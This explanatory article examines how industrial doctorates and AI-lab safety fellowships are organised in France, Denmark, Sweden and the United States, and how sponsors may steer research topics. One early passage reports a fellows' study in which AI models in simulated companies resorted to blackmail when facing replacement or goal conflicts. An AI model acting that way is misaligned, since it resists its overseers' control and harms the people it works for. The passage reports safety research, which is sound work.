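# Joint industry–university doctorates and their influence on AI safety research

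## How joint doctorates and AI-lab fellowships are organised

In an ordinary doctorate, a university admits the student, a professor supervises the research, and academic examiners decide whether the thesis earns the degree. In an industrial doctorate, a company also employs or pays the student, and one of its staff, the company mentor, supervises the work with the professor. Some AI companies also offer lab fellowships, in which they pay and mentor a student or another outsider for a few months. These fellowships don't lead to a degree. Both arrangements can bring people into AI safety research early in their careers, and in both the company that pays (the sponsor) usually has a commercial interest in what they find.

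Safety research aims to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems, though people define its scope differently. OpenAI (2026), announcing a fellowship, lists safety evaluation, robustness, privacy-preserving methods, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse among its priorities. In one example of this work, fellows at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put 16 models into simulated companies, where the models could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. Models from different developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals.

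Companies need safety research for their products. Anthropic reports that one fellow's method for blocking new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) became a key part of the protections on its deployed models. Universities study the same questions as open scientific problems and teach them, and their researchers can examine systems that their employer does not sell. WASP (2025), a large Swedish research programme, includes verifiability, security and robustness among its themes and requires its doctoral students to take a course on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI. AI companies own the most capable models and the computers that run them, while universities have the students and the right to award degrees, so both can gain from a joint arrangement.

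### Industrial doctorates in France, Denmark and Sweden

Industrial doctorates are much older than today's AI companies. According to Kuhn's *Analysis of the Industrial PhD Programme*, Denmark started its scheme in 1971, though participants could not earn a PhD through it until 1988. France followed in 1981 with CIFRE (*Conventions industrielles de formation par la recherche*), which the association ANRT runs for the research ministry. In Sweden, the scheme closest to AI is run by the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), which a private foundation funds.

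The basic design is the same in all three countries. The company employs the student, the university enrols the student and awards the degree, both supply supervisors, and a third party refunds part of the cost. The terms below come from Université PSL's *Webinaire sur les dispositifs CIFRE et COFRA* (2026), a briefing at one of the universities that work with Meta; Innovationsfonden's *Guidelines* (2026), the Danish innovation fund's current rules; and WASP's briefing for applicants.

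| | France: CIFRE | Denmark: Industrial PhD | Sweden: WASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy to the company | €14,000 a year | Up to DKK 17,000 a month, and at most half the salary | SEK 600,000 a year, or 480,000 if the student researches at 80% |
| Money for the university | Negotiated with the company | DKK 360,000 from the fund | 15% funding for the academic supervisor, from WASP |
| Length | Three years | Three years | Four years, or five at 80% |
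| Company supervision | One supervisor | A supervisor and a co-supervisor, who need no research experience | One supervisor, ideally with some research experience |
| Student's time | By contract; sometimes 70% at the company | By agreement, with a real tie to both places | At least 20% at each place |

ANRT made 1,857 CIFRE awards in 2024, and the government is aiming for 2,150 a year by 2027. Small and medium-sized firms make up 45% of the hosts and large companies 38%. The minimum salary for 2026 is €27,600. The subsidy covers about half of that, and the employer may also be able to claim a research tax credit. The company files the application, and the topic has to fit its research and development aims. ANRT then asks a regional research official to assess the company's finances and its capacity to support the student, and an academic to assess the topic, the company's commitment, the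 laboratory and the candidate.

Two contracts follow. The first, between the company and ANRT, covers the subsidy. The second, between the company, the laboratory and the student, covers the research method, the division of the student's time, costs, ownership of results, confidentiality and publication. It is the French version of what companies elsewhere call a sponsored research agreement. According to Université PSL, ANRT is not a party to this second contract. The university therefore negotiates the terms that matter most for a student's independence with the company that wants the work done, while also asking that company for money. The École normale supérieure, a member of PSL, charges a company at least €45,000 over three years.

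A decree of December 2025 now requires employers to attach the research contract to the funding agreement, according to Université Sorbonne Paris Nord's guidance, *Lettre de cadrage du dispositif CIFRE/COFRA*. Université de Lille's *Réforme des CIFRE 2026* adds that the partners must sign the contract before the thesis begins. Students who start under the new rules can at least find out the publication terms before starting the research.

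Denmark gives the student more protection as an employee. Innovationsfonden requires the company to free the student from all unrelated work. It forbids non-compete clauses that limit the student's chances of employment elsewhere, and clauses that would make a student who leaves repay the cost of the training. A private company must also name in its application someone who could take over the project if the company cannot finish it. The university may own no more than a quarter of the company. However, the fund's assessors judge each private-sector project partly by what the results should add to the company's business or earnings, and how likely the company is to use them commercially. A thesis that might show a product to be unsafe could meet that test, since a company can profit from an early warning, but the case is harder to make than for a thesis that improves the product.

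The university has its own incentive to see the project completed. Innovationsfonden withholds 15% of the university's grant until the student has the degree, and keeps the money if the student takes more than five years. The fund must also approve any change of subject that leaves the original project unrecognisable.

In Sweden, the typical industrial doctoral student already works for the company, and WASP aims its scheme mainly at such people. Bernhard Wullt, one of the students at WASP's 2025 briefing, had joined the robotics firm ABB four years before he began a doctorate on motion planning for robot arms. In France, by contrast, ANRT rejects candidates who have already worked for the company for more than nine months in total. Findings about the loyalties of Swedish industrial students may therefore not hold for French ones, who are newer to their firms. In 2025, WASP had more than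 100 active industrial students from around 80 companies, and 33 had finished. Ericsson, Saab and ABB were among the firms most involved, and WASP's list of the largest participants included no frontier AI developers.

In *WASP Industrial PhD Report 2019* (Nielsen, Ynnerman and Årzén, 2019), the Stockholm professor Karl H. Johansson recommends that students spend four days a week at the university and one at the company, because too much time in industry leaves them without a feeling for what research is. He also openly welcomes company influence, calling an industrial student "a fantastic possibility for a company to influence academic research" and citing guest lectures in doctoral courses as an example.

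### A doctorate at Meta, from application to defence

Meta runs industrial doctorates in Europe through its Fundamental AI Research laboratory, FAIR. In *AI Research Assistant (PhD)*, an advertisement for posts in Paris, it offers three-year fixed-term contracts to master's students who plan to enrol with a partner institution, such as PSL, Sorbonne University or the national research bodies Inria and CNRS. Meta employs and pays the student, a FAIR scientist and an academic jointly supervise the work, and the academic side awards the degree. Meta expects the work to be open science and open source. The advertisement does not mention CIFRE, although a three-year contract of this kind would fit the scheme.

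One thesis with a clear connection to safety is *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), whose author worked at FAIR and with a group at Inria in Rennes. A watermark here is a signal that people do not notice but software can detect, used to identify pictures or text made by a machine. Readers can follow the stages of such a doctorate by combining the thesis's acknowledgements with Meta's own account of how it manages the programme.

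The company's influence can begin before the doctorate. The watermarking thesis credits a colleague with introducing its author to the subject during an internship before the PhD. Candidates without such an internship apply to Meta, which fills places on a rolling basis and advises applying early in the search for a doctoral programme. Meta will then often choose a candidate first, but the university still has to accept them. At Sorbonne, the doctoral school is responsible for recruiting, monitoring and training candidates, and for the defence, according to *Doctoral level*, a page from SCAI, the university's AI centre.

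The next step is to choose a mentor and a project. Meta's *Research Program Manager, Academic Relations* (2026), a job advertisement for the person who will run the doctoral programme, is more informative about how this works than anything Meta tells prospective students. The manager matches students with mentors and works with FAIR researchers to define the scope of projects. The manager is also supposed to bring company mentors and academic advisers into agreement on research direction. The academic side has a more secure role if the doctorate runs under CIFRE, because USPN tells its laboratories that both partners must write the scientific programme, whichever of them had the idea.

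The manager also negotiates the sponsored research agreement with the university, which gives the company a second opportunity to shape the work. This is perhaps the one least visible to the student, because the two institutions may settle confidentiality and ownership before the student has any results. At USPN, the university and the company usually co-own their joint results, and the university insists on remaining able to publish. These are one French university's general terms for its partners, and Meta's agreements may differ.

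During the research, the company influences the student mostly as any workplace does. The watermarking thesis thanks twenty FAIR colleagues by first name for discussions and collaboration, alongside the group in Rennes. Working with so many able colleagues is a large part of the appeal of such a post. Over three years, the student also absorbs their sense of which problems are interesting, and they all work for the same firm. The company can also decide which computers, models and data the student may use.

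Meta's job advertisement states an expectation of openness, which is a favourable sign but gives students no right to publish. Meta also lists publication plans among the subjects on which its manager should align mentors and advisers. The company has the least formal power at the defence, because the doctoral school organises it and the university decides on the degree. Even then, a student whose three-year contract is about to run out may be hoping for another, and Meta describes the programme as a driver of its "talent pipeline".

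### What researchers have found out about industrial doctorates

Compagnucci and Spigarelli's *Industrial doctorates* (2024) is the most complete survey of research on such degrees. They searched two large databases of scholarly literature for English-language articles that used the terms "industrial PhD", "industrial doctorate" or "industrial doctoral education", and kept 35 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. They then followed citations to find 19 more, each cited at least ten times, for a total of 54 papers from 2002 to 2023.

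Of those papers, 45 concern Europe, three Australia and New Zealand, and one Africa; the other five have no particular region. None is about the United States, Canada, China, Japan or South Korea, so these papers cover none of the countries where the largest AI developers have their headquarters. The search terms may explain some of that gap. An American student with a company co-adviser rarely has a degree with "industrial" in its name, so a paper about such students would be easy to miss. None of the 54 titles mentions artificial intelligence. The closest paper is a Finnish one on what goes wrong in industrial doctorates in information and communication technology.

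The methods are a further limitation. Compagnucci and Spigarelli classify 36 of the papers as qualitative, which in this field mostly means interviews and case studies. Five are quantitative, six mix both approaches, and the rest are theoretical papers or earlier reviews. No quantitative study follows the same people over time. Fourteen papers look only at students and graduates, and two look only at companies.

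Some of the scholars whom Compagnucci and Spigarelli cite fear that company partnerships compromise students' freedom and universities' autonomy, and one group describes students as a token that professors offer to industry in return for money and equipment. Interviews can show that this happens in some cases, but not how often, or whether having a company supervisor changes the thesis a student writes.

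Government evaluations of industrial PhDs have measured economic outcomes. Kuhn used Danish registers to compare about 430 industrial PhD graduates with ordinary PhDs and with similar university graduates, and found that they earned some 7 to 10% more than either group. He also matched companies that had hosted students with similar companies that had not. The hosts' patent applications rose after they took a student, and their profits and staff numbers did better than those of the comparison group, but he found no robust effect on productivity. These results can help a ministry judge whether its subsidy benefits the economy, but they don't show whether the graduates chose their own research questions or could publish unwelcome findings.

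### The campus partnership at Berkeley

In the United States a company can work with doctoral students without employing them. The Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab (BAIR) set up its Open Research Commons in 2019 with Facebook, Amazon, Google, Samsung and Wave Computing. Facebook AI (2019), as Meta's research arm was then called, planned up to eight joint projects a year for five years, each involving a Berkeley student, a Berkeley professor and a Facebook researcher. The student stays enrolled at the University of California, which awards the degree, and the company takes part in a project within the doctorate rather than the whole doctorate.

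Companies contribute in different ways. Microsoft Research says it supports doctoral students' work on its joint projects and provides computing through its Azure cloud service. Facebook supplied researchers and had its own committee to identify suitable projects. The partners expected to publish all the research and release the code.

A student in this position is formally more independent than one at FAIR in Paris, because the student has a professor on site and no employment contract with the company. However, the professor may also have ties to the company. Jitendra Malik, who announced Facebook's participation, was both a founding director of BAIR and a research director at Facebook AI. Holding a university post and a company job at the same time is called dual affiliation, and Facebook AI credited dual-affiliated professors with much of the help in creating the partnership.

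### Lab fellowships

The arrangements described so far cover AI or science in general, with safety as one subject among many, whereas the lab fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI are devoted to safety. An Anthropic fellowship is full time and lasts four months. Anthropic's job description for the May and July 2026 cohorts offered a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States, £2,310 in Britain or 4,300 Canadian dollars in Canada, with a desk in Berkeley or London. An American fellow would receive about $65,000 over the four months, and the company adds roughly $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose from these and shape them with their mentors. Constellation, an organisation in Berkeley, has taken the applications, according to a listing by Effective Altruism.

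Anthropic's fellowship has grown quickly, with more than 200 fellows since early 2025 by the company's count. Over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company full time. Anthropic has also advertised a publication rate of over 80%, but that figure covers a single earlier cohort, according to the version of the call reproduced in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. The 65% figure better represents the whole programme, and it may rise as recent fellows finish their papers.

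OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI pays fellows a monthly stipend, provides mentors and computing support, and expects them to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation. OpenAI describes them as external researchers and gives them credits for its public interface but no access to its internal systems.

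Neither fellowship involves a university. There is no professor, doctoral school or examination, and students who take part do so alongside a degree or between degrees. The fellowships are still relevant to joint doctorates because a company might influence fellows in several of the same ways as doctoral students. A company mentor proposes or guides the project, the company pays, and it may later offer a job. The fellowships also draw on some of the same people. The University of Chicago, for example, advertises Anthropic's programme to its graduate students. Because these programmes do only safety research, they provide direct evidence on a subject that research on industrial doctorates has hardly touched.

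That evidence should be applied to doctorates with caution. A fellow has four or five months and aims for one publishable result, so they almost have to start with a project that a mentor has already thought through. A doctoral student has years to move away from the starting point, and WASP warns companies that very few students end up with a thesis on exactly the problem they first set out to solve. We can therefore infer little about how far a company steers a thesis from its heavy influence over fellowship topics. Publication rates are also hard to compare, because a doctorate normally produces several papers and a university will not award the degree without a thesis.

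The 35% of fellows who joined Anthropic can't be used to predict how many industrial doctoral students will join their host companies. Many people presumably apply for a fellowship because they want to work at the company, which selects them with care, whereas most Swedish industrial doctoral students have the job before they start. Fellows can also be less closely tied to the company than doctoral students are. Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's stay outside its internal systems, while a doctoral student at FAIR is on the company's payroll for three years and works among its staff. If that student learns something damaging about an unreleased model, an employee's obligations apply. A fellow who has used only the public product may never learn such things.

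## How a student's research topic is chosen

A company can narrow the choice of topic before any student applies by publishing a list of subjects it wants to fund. The student then applies, pairs up with a company mentor and agrees on a project. In a joint doctorate, a professor must also agree to the project. The project may change later. The company has a say at each step, but a doctoral student who disagrees with it has more time and more allies than a fellow would.

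### From a list of priorities to an agreed project

The lab fellowships list their research areas most explicitly. Anthropic named five for applications due in January 2026. One is scalable oversight, which means keeping models helpful and honest once they are more capable than the people supervising them. Another is adversarial robustness and AI control, which is about keeping a system harmless in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. A third is "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to study how such faults arise. The other two are mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings, and the possible welfare of AI systems. OpenAI's fellowship has a broader list, which includes ethics as well as technical subjects.

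Both companies present their lists as examples, so topics that aren't on them aren't forbidden. An applicant competing for a place would probably still hesitate to propose one, because the people reading the application have already said what interests them.

The application also narrows the choice of methods. Anthropic requires fluent Python and expects an empirical project. OpenAI welcomes social scientists but is especially interested in "empirically grounded" and technically strong work. A mathematical theory of oversight or a study of how companies decide to release a model would be a poor fit for Anthropic's safety fellowship, although both would be safety research on a broad definition.

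At the matching stage, Anthropic's mentors decide which projects to pitch, and fellows choose among them. Short programmes commonly work this way, including those not run by AI companies. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the projects and mentors that four such programmes advertised, and describes the projects as "more like a bet than a menu", since each reflects a senior person's view of what will matter. A professor with a grant also tends to have a topic in mind for the next student. Few newcomers choose with complete freedom, so the fair comparison is between a topic that a company mentor suggests and one that another senior researcher suggests.

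Inexperience doesn't fully explain the arrangement, because Anthropic also uses it with experienced people. In November 2026 it invited professors, company founders and senior engineers to apply for a residency of six weeks to six months. Anthropic values their ability to frame a research agenda, but they will work on problems that its researchers have outlined and matched to their interests. They may be new to machine learning, and six weeks is very little time to find their own problem.

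The partnership between Facebook and the Berkeley AI lab BAIR gave the university more say in the choice of topic. Jitendra Malik, who belonged to both institutions, told Facebook AI that they would work through "triangles of partnerships", each made up of a student, a Berkeley professor and a Facebook researcher working on a research project. Because a project needed all three, any of them could block it by declining to take part. Facebook also had a scientific committee, led by its own researcher Piotr Dollar, to identify projects that could advance students' research and have an impact in the real world. The company therefore influenced the choice through both the researcher in each triangle and the committee. It listed robotics, computer vision, reinforcement learning, computational linguistics and "other topics" as subjects, but did not mention safety.

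Sponsors also had some influence over the wider programme. Wave Computing, another founding company, joined other firms on the programme's advisory board, according to Fierce Electronics' *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research*.

If nobody at Facebook was interested in a Berkeley student's idea, the student could still pursue it with their professor. The student would lose a collaborator and perhaps some computing power, but keep their place in the doctoral program. At FAIR in Paris, the company pays the student's salary, so the student has more to lose from a disagreement about the topic.

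Company researchers do not always press for the topics their company wants. Malik told Axios in *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) that researchers in corporate labs were free to set their agendas according to their own interests. He was working at Facebook at the time and had reason to describe it favourably, but many industrial scientists do have considerable freedom. If he was right, a student at Berkeley might have worked with a Facebook scientist who was following personal curiosity rather than a product plan. Facebook still decided which scientists to hire, though, and could have hired people whose interests already suited it.

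After the partners agree on a scope, a doctoral student still has years to move away from it, whereas a fellow in a four-month program who abandons a project halfway through has only two months left to produce a paper.

### How Anthropic's calls for fellows have changed

A sponsor can also change its priorities between intakes. The table compares Anthropic's calls with a notice that USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, published for its students.

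| Call or notice | Stated purpose | Fields open to fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, deadline January 2025 | To accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent | AI safety |
| Anthropic, deadline January 2026 | The same | AI safety, with a partner programme in AI security |
| Anthropic, deadline April 2026 | To foster AI research and engineering talent | AI safety; AI security; machine-learning systems and performance; reinforcement learning; economics and societal impacts |
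| USC Viterbi, September 2026 | Not stated | The first four of these, plus a track at the Anthropic Institute on economics and policy |

Anthropic's first call was for a pilot of 10 to 15 people, and it wanted each to produce a safety paper as first or joint first author. A year later it was still looking for people who were "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" and wanted to move into safety research full time. By April 2026 it was asking for applicants who wanted to make AI safe and beneficial and to move into "empirical AI research", though it kept the catastrophic-risk criterion for the safety track. Anthropic said it was extending the programme to other teams because the safety programme had been successful.

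Some of the new work aims to improve capabilities rather than safety. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing a task well. Anthropic suggests that fellows on the reinforcement learning track might build training environments to improve Claude's capabilities in their own field, and might also build environments for safety-related tasks. Anthropic describes some fellows' projects as "capabilities-focused" and supports those fellows directly, while Constellation, its partner in Berkeley, supports those working on safety and security. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertises a separate fellowship for philosophers, lawyers, economists and other experts. These fellows get "a concrete, scoped project" and evaluate, improve and apply Claude's abilities in their disciplines.

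The application now has more influence over what a newcomer studies. Anthropic asks applicants which track they prefer but considers them for every track by default. Someone who applies because they are concerned about safety could therefore receive an offer to work on capabilities.

This doesn't mean that Anthropic supports less safety research than before. The safety track had the same five areas in April as in January, and the programme has grown a lot since that small pilot. The calls don't give the number of places on each track, so safety could have a smaller share of the programme but more fellows than ever. But from the July 2026 cohort onwards, anyone who counts Anthropic fellows as new safety researchers will need to check which track they were on.

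### A watermarking thesis that suited Meta and Inria

Pierre Fernandez's thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, is on a safety topic that both a company and a public research institute had reason to want. His advisers were Teddy Furon at Inria and Hervé Jégou and Matthijs Douze at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, although Jégou left halfway through. Fernandez thanks a colleague for "making the CIFRE what it is today", which suggests that Meta's doctoral programme has used the French subsidy scheme. If his own doctorate did, an academic assessor outside the partnership would have reviewed the topic before it began.

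The idea came from the company side, during Fernandez's internship at FAIR, but a product team doesn't seem to have ordered it. In his CV, Fernandez says he started Meta's watermarking research as part of the doctoral programme, and that a team formed around it only later.

The topic changed as the work went on. His first two papers, from 2022 and 2023, were about tracing images on social platforms and finding copies of them, a problem Meta faces every day in moderating what its users post. From the autumn of 2023, his papers turned to AI-generated content. In one, he and his colleagues adjusted an image generator so that every picture it made contained a hidden signature. If a developer instead adds the signature after each picture is generated, people who use a released copy of the model can skip that step. Building the signature into the generator lets the developer release the model and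 still trace its pictures. Another paper applied the idea to speech, with a detector that checks each sixteen-thousandth of a second for a watermark and can therefore find a short cloned passage in a long recording.

In 2024 the work moved on to the models. Fernandez and his co-authors showed that a company that watermarks its language model's output can sometimes tell when someone has trained another model on it. In some settings they could detect this with less than a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the second model's training text was watermarked.

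Both sides gained from Fernandez's doctoral work. The research appeared at leading conferences, mostly with public code, when governments in the European Union, China and the United States were turning to watermarks to identify AI-generated content. Meta used the work in its image generator and speech systems. After he joined the company as a researcher, it also used watermarking research and models on Facebook and Instagram, where he estimates that automatic copy detection saves $1.4 million a year.

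Some chapters of the thesis are more closely related to safety than others. Those on AI-generated images and speech are clearly meant to reduce harm. The last technical chapter describes how to give each customer a copy of a model with slightly different weights but identical behaviour, so that the owner can tell who leaked it. Fernandez argues that tracing models can also help stop harmful applications from spreading, but the most obvious beneficiary is the company that owns the model. A topic can come to serve the sponsor more directly in this way while the research remains sound.

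Fernandez examined the weaknesses of his own methods, including ways for an attacker to remove the watermarks. We can learn little from his case about how a disagreement would have ended, because there is no sign of one. We would learn more about Meta's influence from a student who had wanted to study something the company disliked. Readers of a finished thesis rarely learn which topics the partners dropped.

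### How funding can shift a field without instructions

Research on watermarking, Fernandez's subject, grew in the 1990s, when film and music companies needed to protect digital copies, and declined somewhat in the 2010s. It has grown again since 2020, and he thinks the likely reasons are the spread of generative models and companies' need to protect expensive ones, which have brought new money to the field.

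Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, explain how companies can influence research even when every scientist is honest. In the late 1970s, heart specialists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The cautious ones wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which took years to measure. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the second group. Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies began paying him. With their money, he and others like him published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became the standard one. When Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast, found signs of deadly side effects, companies cancelled his contracts.

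A large trial eventually showed in 1989 that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

To check that this could happen without any unconscious bias, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers. Each researcher repeatedly tests whichever of two treatments seems better, shares the results and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Treatment A really works 50% of the time and treatment B 45%, but the researchers' methods differ, and some make B look better than it is. In each round there is a 2% chance that someone leaves. The newcomer who replaces them copies the method of an existing researcher, *k*, with a probability that depends on how many trials everyone runs:

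P(copy *k*) = trials run by *k* ÷ trials run by all the researchers

The company wants the community to settle on B. It pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes B look better than a set threshold, and leaves everyone else alone. The funded researchers then have more influence on their colleagues' beliefs and train more of the newcomers. Even modest funding makes the community noticeably less likely to settle on A, and more funding lowers the likelihood further. The effect disappears if all the researchers use the same method, because the company then has nobody to favour.

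An independent funder could make matters worse. When Holman and Bruner's model included a funder that rewarded the most productive researchers, it often rewarded people whose productivity came from the company. The community did better when the funder ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

Their model is about methods, and one treatment really is better. Neither of two research topics has to be wrong, but students can inherit topics in much the same way. In an invented example, 100 doctoral places are divided equally between topic A, which a company sponsors, and topic B, which it doesn't. The students are equally able, but the company's computers and engineers help A's students publish three papers for every two by B's. If universities then allocate the next 100 places in proportion to papers, A gets 60 of them. The ratio of A's places to B's grows by half each round, so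 A's share then rises to 69% and 77% in the next two rounds, without anyone telling students what to study.

The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that universities allocate places in proportion to papers. If they allocate only half of the places that way and divide the rest equally between the topics, A's share levels off at about 59%. B can also gain students while its share falls. If the total number of places doubles each round in the original example, B's places rise from 50 to 80, 123 and then 183. Topic A's growth might also be justified, if the company has spotted a problem that professors had missed. The model shows how a sponsor can gain influence over a field, but it can't be used to judge whether that influence harms the field.

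Fernandez's career shares some of these features. His doctoral topic, watermarking, grew into a Meta team of eight within a year, and he has since mentored a doctoral student and a postdoctoral researcher who both joined the team. This is how a topic passes from one generation of researchers to the next, but one success can't show that watermarking displaced other topics.

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that industrial selection is a danger in research on technology companies generally. They also describe a related strategy, in which a company funds sound research that draws attention away from its product. For instance, Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing bad content. Such studies can be useful, but they treat users' behaviour, rather than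 the platform's design, as the problem. The article supports its argument with examples, mostly from social media, and doesn't measure how often this happens in AI.

A similar bias in AI safety might favour research on people who misuse models over research on faults in the models. The fellowship lists only partly fit this pattern. OpenAI's list includes severe misuse, but Anthropic's work on model organisms and control is about what the models themselves might do wrong.

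### What students and academics report

The best evidence against the claim that industry sponsorship harms graduate students comes from Behrens and Gray's *Unintended consequences of cooperative research* (2001). They studied 482 engineering graduate students at six American universities and found no support for the claim in the climate for academic freedom or the other outcomes they examined. The largest differences were between sponsored and unsponsored projects, which suggests that having an outside sponsor mattered more than whether that sponsor was a company.

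This is some evidence against many critics' assumption that company money is worse for students than other outside money. A study with several hundred students and a comparison group is a better guide than a few anecdotes about bad experiences. The finding also fits common experience in engineering, where a practical problem from a company can make a good thesis.

Behrens and Gray's study is less helpful on AI safety. It is 25 years old, and engineering sponsors usually want a student to make something work, whereas a company that sponsors safety research may be paying someone to look for faults in a product it already sells. The students were also not a sample of industrial doctoral students on company payrolls, let alone of lab fellows. Most importantly, Behrens and Gray looked at effects on students, while industrial selection affects a field. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, no researcher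 loses any freedom, and the community still goes wrong. If Holman and Bruner are right, we would expect students to be unharmed, so that finding can't count against them. Testing their idea in AI would require following topics, funding and student places over many years.

A company can also affect the topic of a student it has never paid, if it pays for the professor's research. When David Blumenthal of Harvard Medical School surveyed research trainees, 20% had direct support from industry and another 15% worked with professors who had it, according to The Scientist's *Student-Faculty Ties Examined*.

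More recent evidence on AI comes from academics rather than students. For *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 members of six university AI networks in the United States, Britain and Australia between May 2022 and March 2023. Some said they had changed their research agendas to match what industry wanted, and worried that this stifled promising directions. Others worried more that companies would lose interest in their work. One humanities scholar said they had made a pragmatic choice to "shape a research agenda that could get funded", and that their work would otherwise have looked more traditional.

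Universities and national funders also played a part. They reward academics for applied work with outside partners, and insecure jobs make it sensible to stay employable in industry. Another interviewee described humanities researchers rebranding themselves as experts in AI ethics because there was a little money in it. That money drew people towards questions about the harms of AI, though perhaps towards the versions that funders found easiest to recognise.

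Berman and colleagues recruited people through direct approaches and personal referrals, so their interviews can't be used to estimate what proportion of academics behave like this. The interviews are still relevant to doctorates because academics like these propose topics to students. Some interviewees also said they reframed their work to look closer to industry's interests. This may be fairly harmless, since a professor who describes an existing project in a company's vocabulary on a funding application can still offer it to the next student, unlike one who drops the project.

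## Supervisors on the company payroll and students it may hire

Some academics Berman and colleagues interviewed changed their research to try to attract company money. Other professors draw a company salary while supervising doctoral students, who may hope to work for the same company. These loyalties can affect a thesis even if no contract mentions them, because a student can usually guess what a supervisor or future employer would like to see.

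### Dual affiliation at Facebook

In July 2018, Facebook opened an AI research lab in Pittsburgh and hired several academics for it and for its labs in Seattle, London and Menlo Park. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, wrote in the announcement (Facebook, 2018) that dual affiliation was common across its research lab, FAIR. He was a professor at New York University (NYU) himself, and he named seven colleagues who also held posts at universities from Montreal to Tel Aviv. They could keep teaching and advising graduate students.

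LeCun spent 80% of his time at Facebook, according to Axios. Jessica Hodgins, who was to run the Pittsburgh lab, and her colleague Abhinav Gupta joined Facebook part time and kept their teaching and research duties at Carnegie Mellon University.

Facebook also planned to support the professors' doctoral students. Some would work with FAIR researchers as well as their own professors, while professors would direct the others "on topics of interest to FAIR". Facebook raised the number of students in its French CIFRE programme from 15 to 40, and gave millions of dollars to the universities it had hired from.

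Other companies made similar arrangements. Seven Oxford academics joined the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and three of them remained professors at Oxford, as Matthews (2018) reported in *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* Google, which bought DeepMind that year, gave their departments a seven-figure sum.

Students are a large part of what a professor can offer a company. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon and a former Google employee, told Matthews that corporate researchers get "really excited" about one intern for a summer, while a professor works with five to ten graduate students. A company that hires a professor part-time may gain a connection to the professor's whole research group.

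### The argument over serving two masters

Berkeley professor Ben Recht and two other computer scientists argued in a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", that dual affiliation harms students and hobbles research and innovation, according to Axios. Jitendra Malik, one of Recht's Berkeley colleagues, was already spending most of his time at Facebook while still advising Berkeley students.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, pointed out that an industrial lab's researchers are "also accountable to the corporation". He suggested that professors split their time equally between company and university, instead of giving the company 80%. Students would see more of their supervisors, but the conflict of interest would remain, because a professor who works for a company half the week has much the same reasons to want it to succeed as one who works there four days a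 week.

LeCun replied that professors of medicine and law had long worked like this. According to *Facebook's Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs* (Vanian, 2018), he said that dual affiliation let professors keep their academic posts and gave them engineering support they couldn't otherwise get. He told GeekWire and other reporters that Facebook took only one or two people from each university and was "not too possessive" about intellectual property. He also argued that it would be stupid for Facebook to "kill the pipeline", because it needed universities to train its future hires.

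His point about keeping professors in their posts is good if they would otherwise have left. Moore's school, with a faculty of around 200, was losing 10 to 15 people a year to industry and getting about five back. Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, makes the same case in *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024), an article from UIDP, a network of universities and companies: "Having half a faculty member is better than having zero."

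When professors take half-time company jobs, students gain teaching and supervision only if more than half of those professors would otherwise have left the university completely. Suppose 100 professors take such jobs, and a fraction *p* of them would have left if half-time jobs hadn't existed. Students get the equivalent of 50 full-time professors with dual affiliation and 100 × (1 − *p*) without it, so they gain only if *p* is more than one half. If the professors spend 80% of their time at the company, as LeCun did, *p* has to be more than four fifths.

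Estimating *p* is hard because professors who accept such a job may not know what they would have done without it. Even so, *p* has probably risen since 2018. Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*. That researcher had founded a start-up and may never have considered a university post, but professors with similar skills can see what companies will pay. Meanwhile, real academic salaries are flat or declining, as the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* notes.

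The quality of a professor's time matters as well as the quantity. A half-time supervisor who can offer a company's engineers and computers may be more useful to some students than a full-time one who spends half the year writing grant applications. LeCun was right to mention this, and Facebook's money for university departments could reduce the time professors spend on those applications.

His other arguments are less helpful to a doctoral student. Facebook's limit on hires protects departments. A large department can cope when a single professor goes part time, but that professor's students lose half or more of their supervisor's time. The comparison with medicine also has a weakness. A professor of surgery who operates at a teaching hospital has two employers, but the hospital doesn't usually sell what the professor studies. A closer parallel to an AI safety researcher at an AI company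 would be a professor who is on a drug company's payroll and supervises research on its drugs.

The pipeline argument is true but incomplete. A company that wants to hire a professor's students has a strong reason to want them well trained, but much less reason to care whether they are independent of the company.

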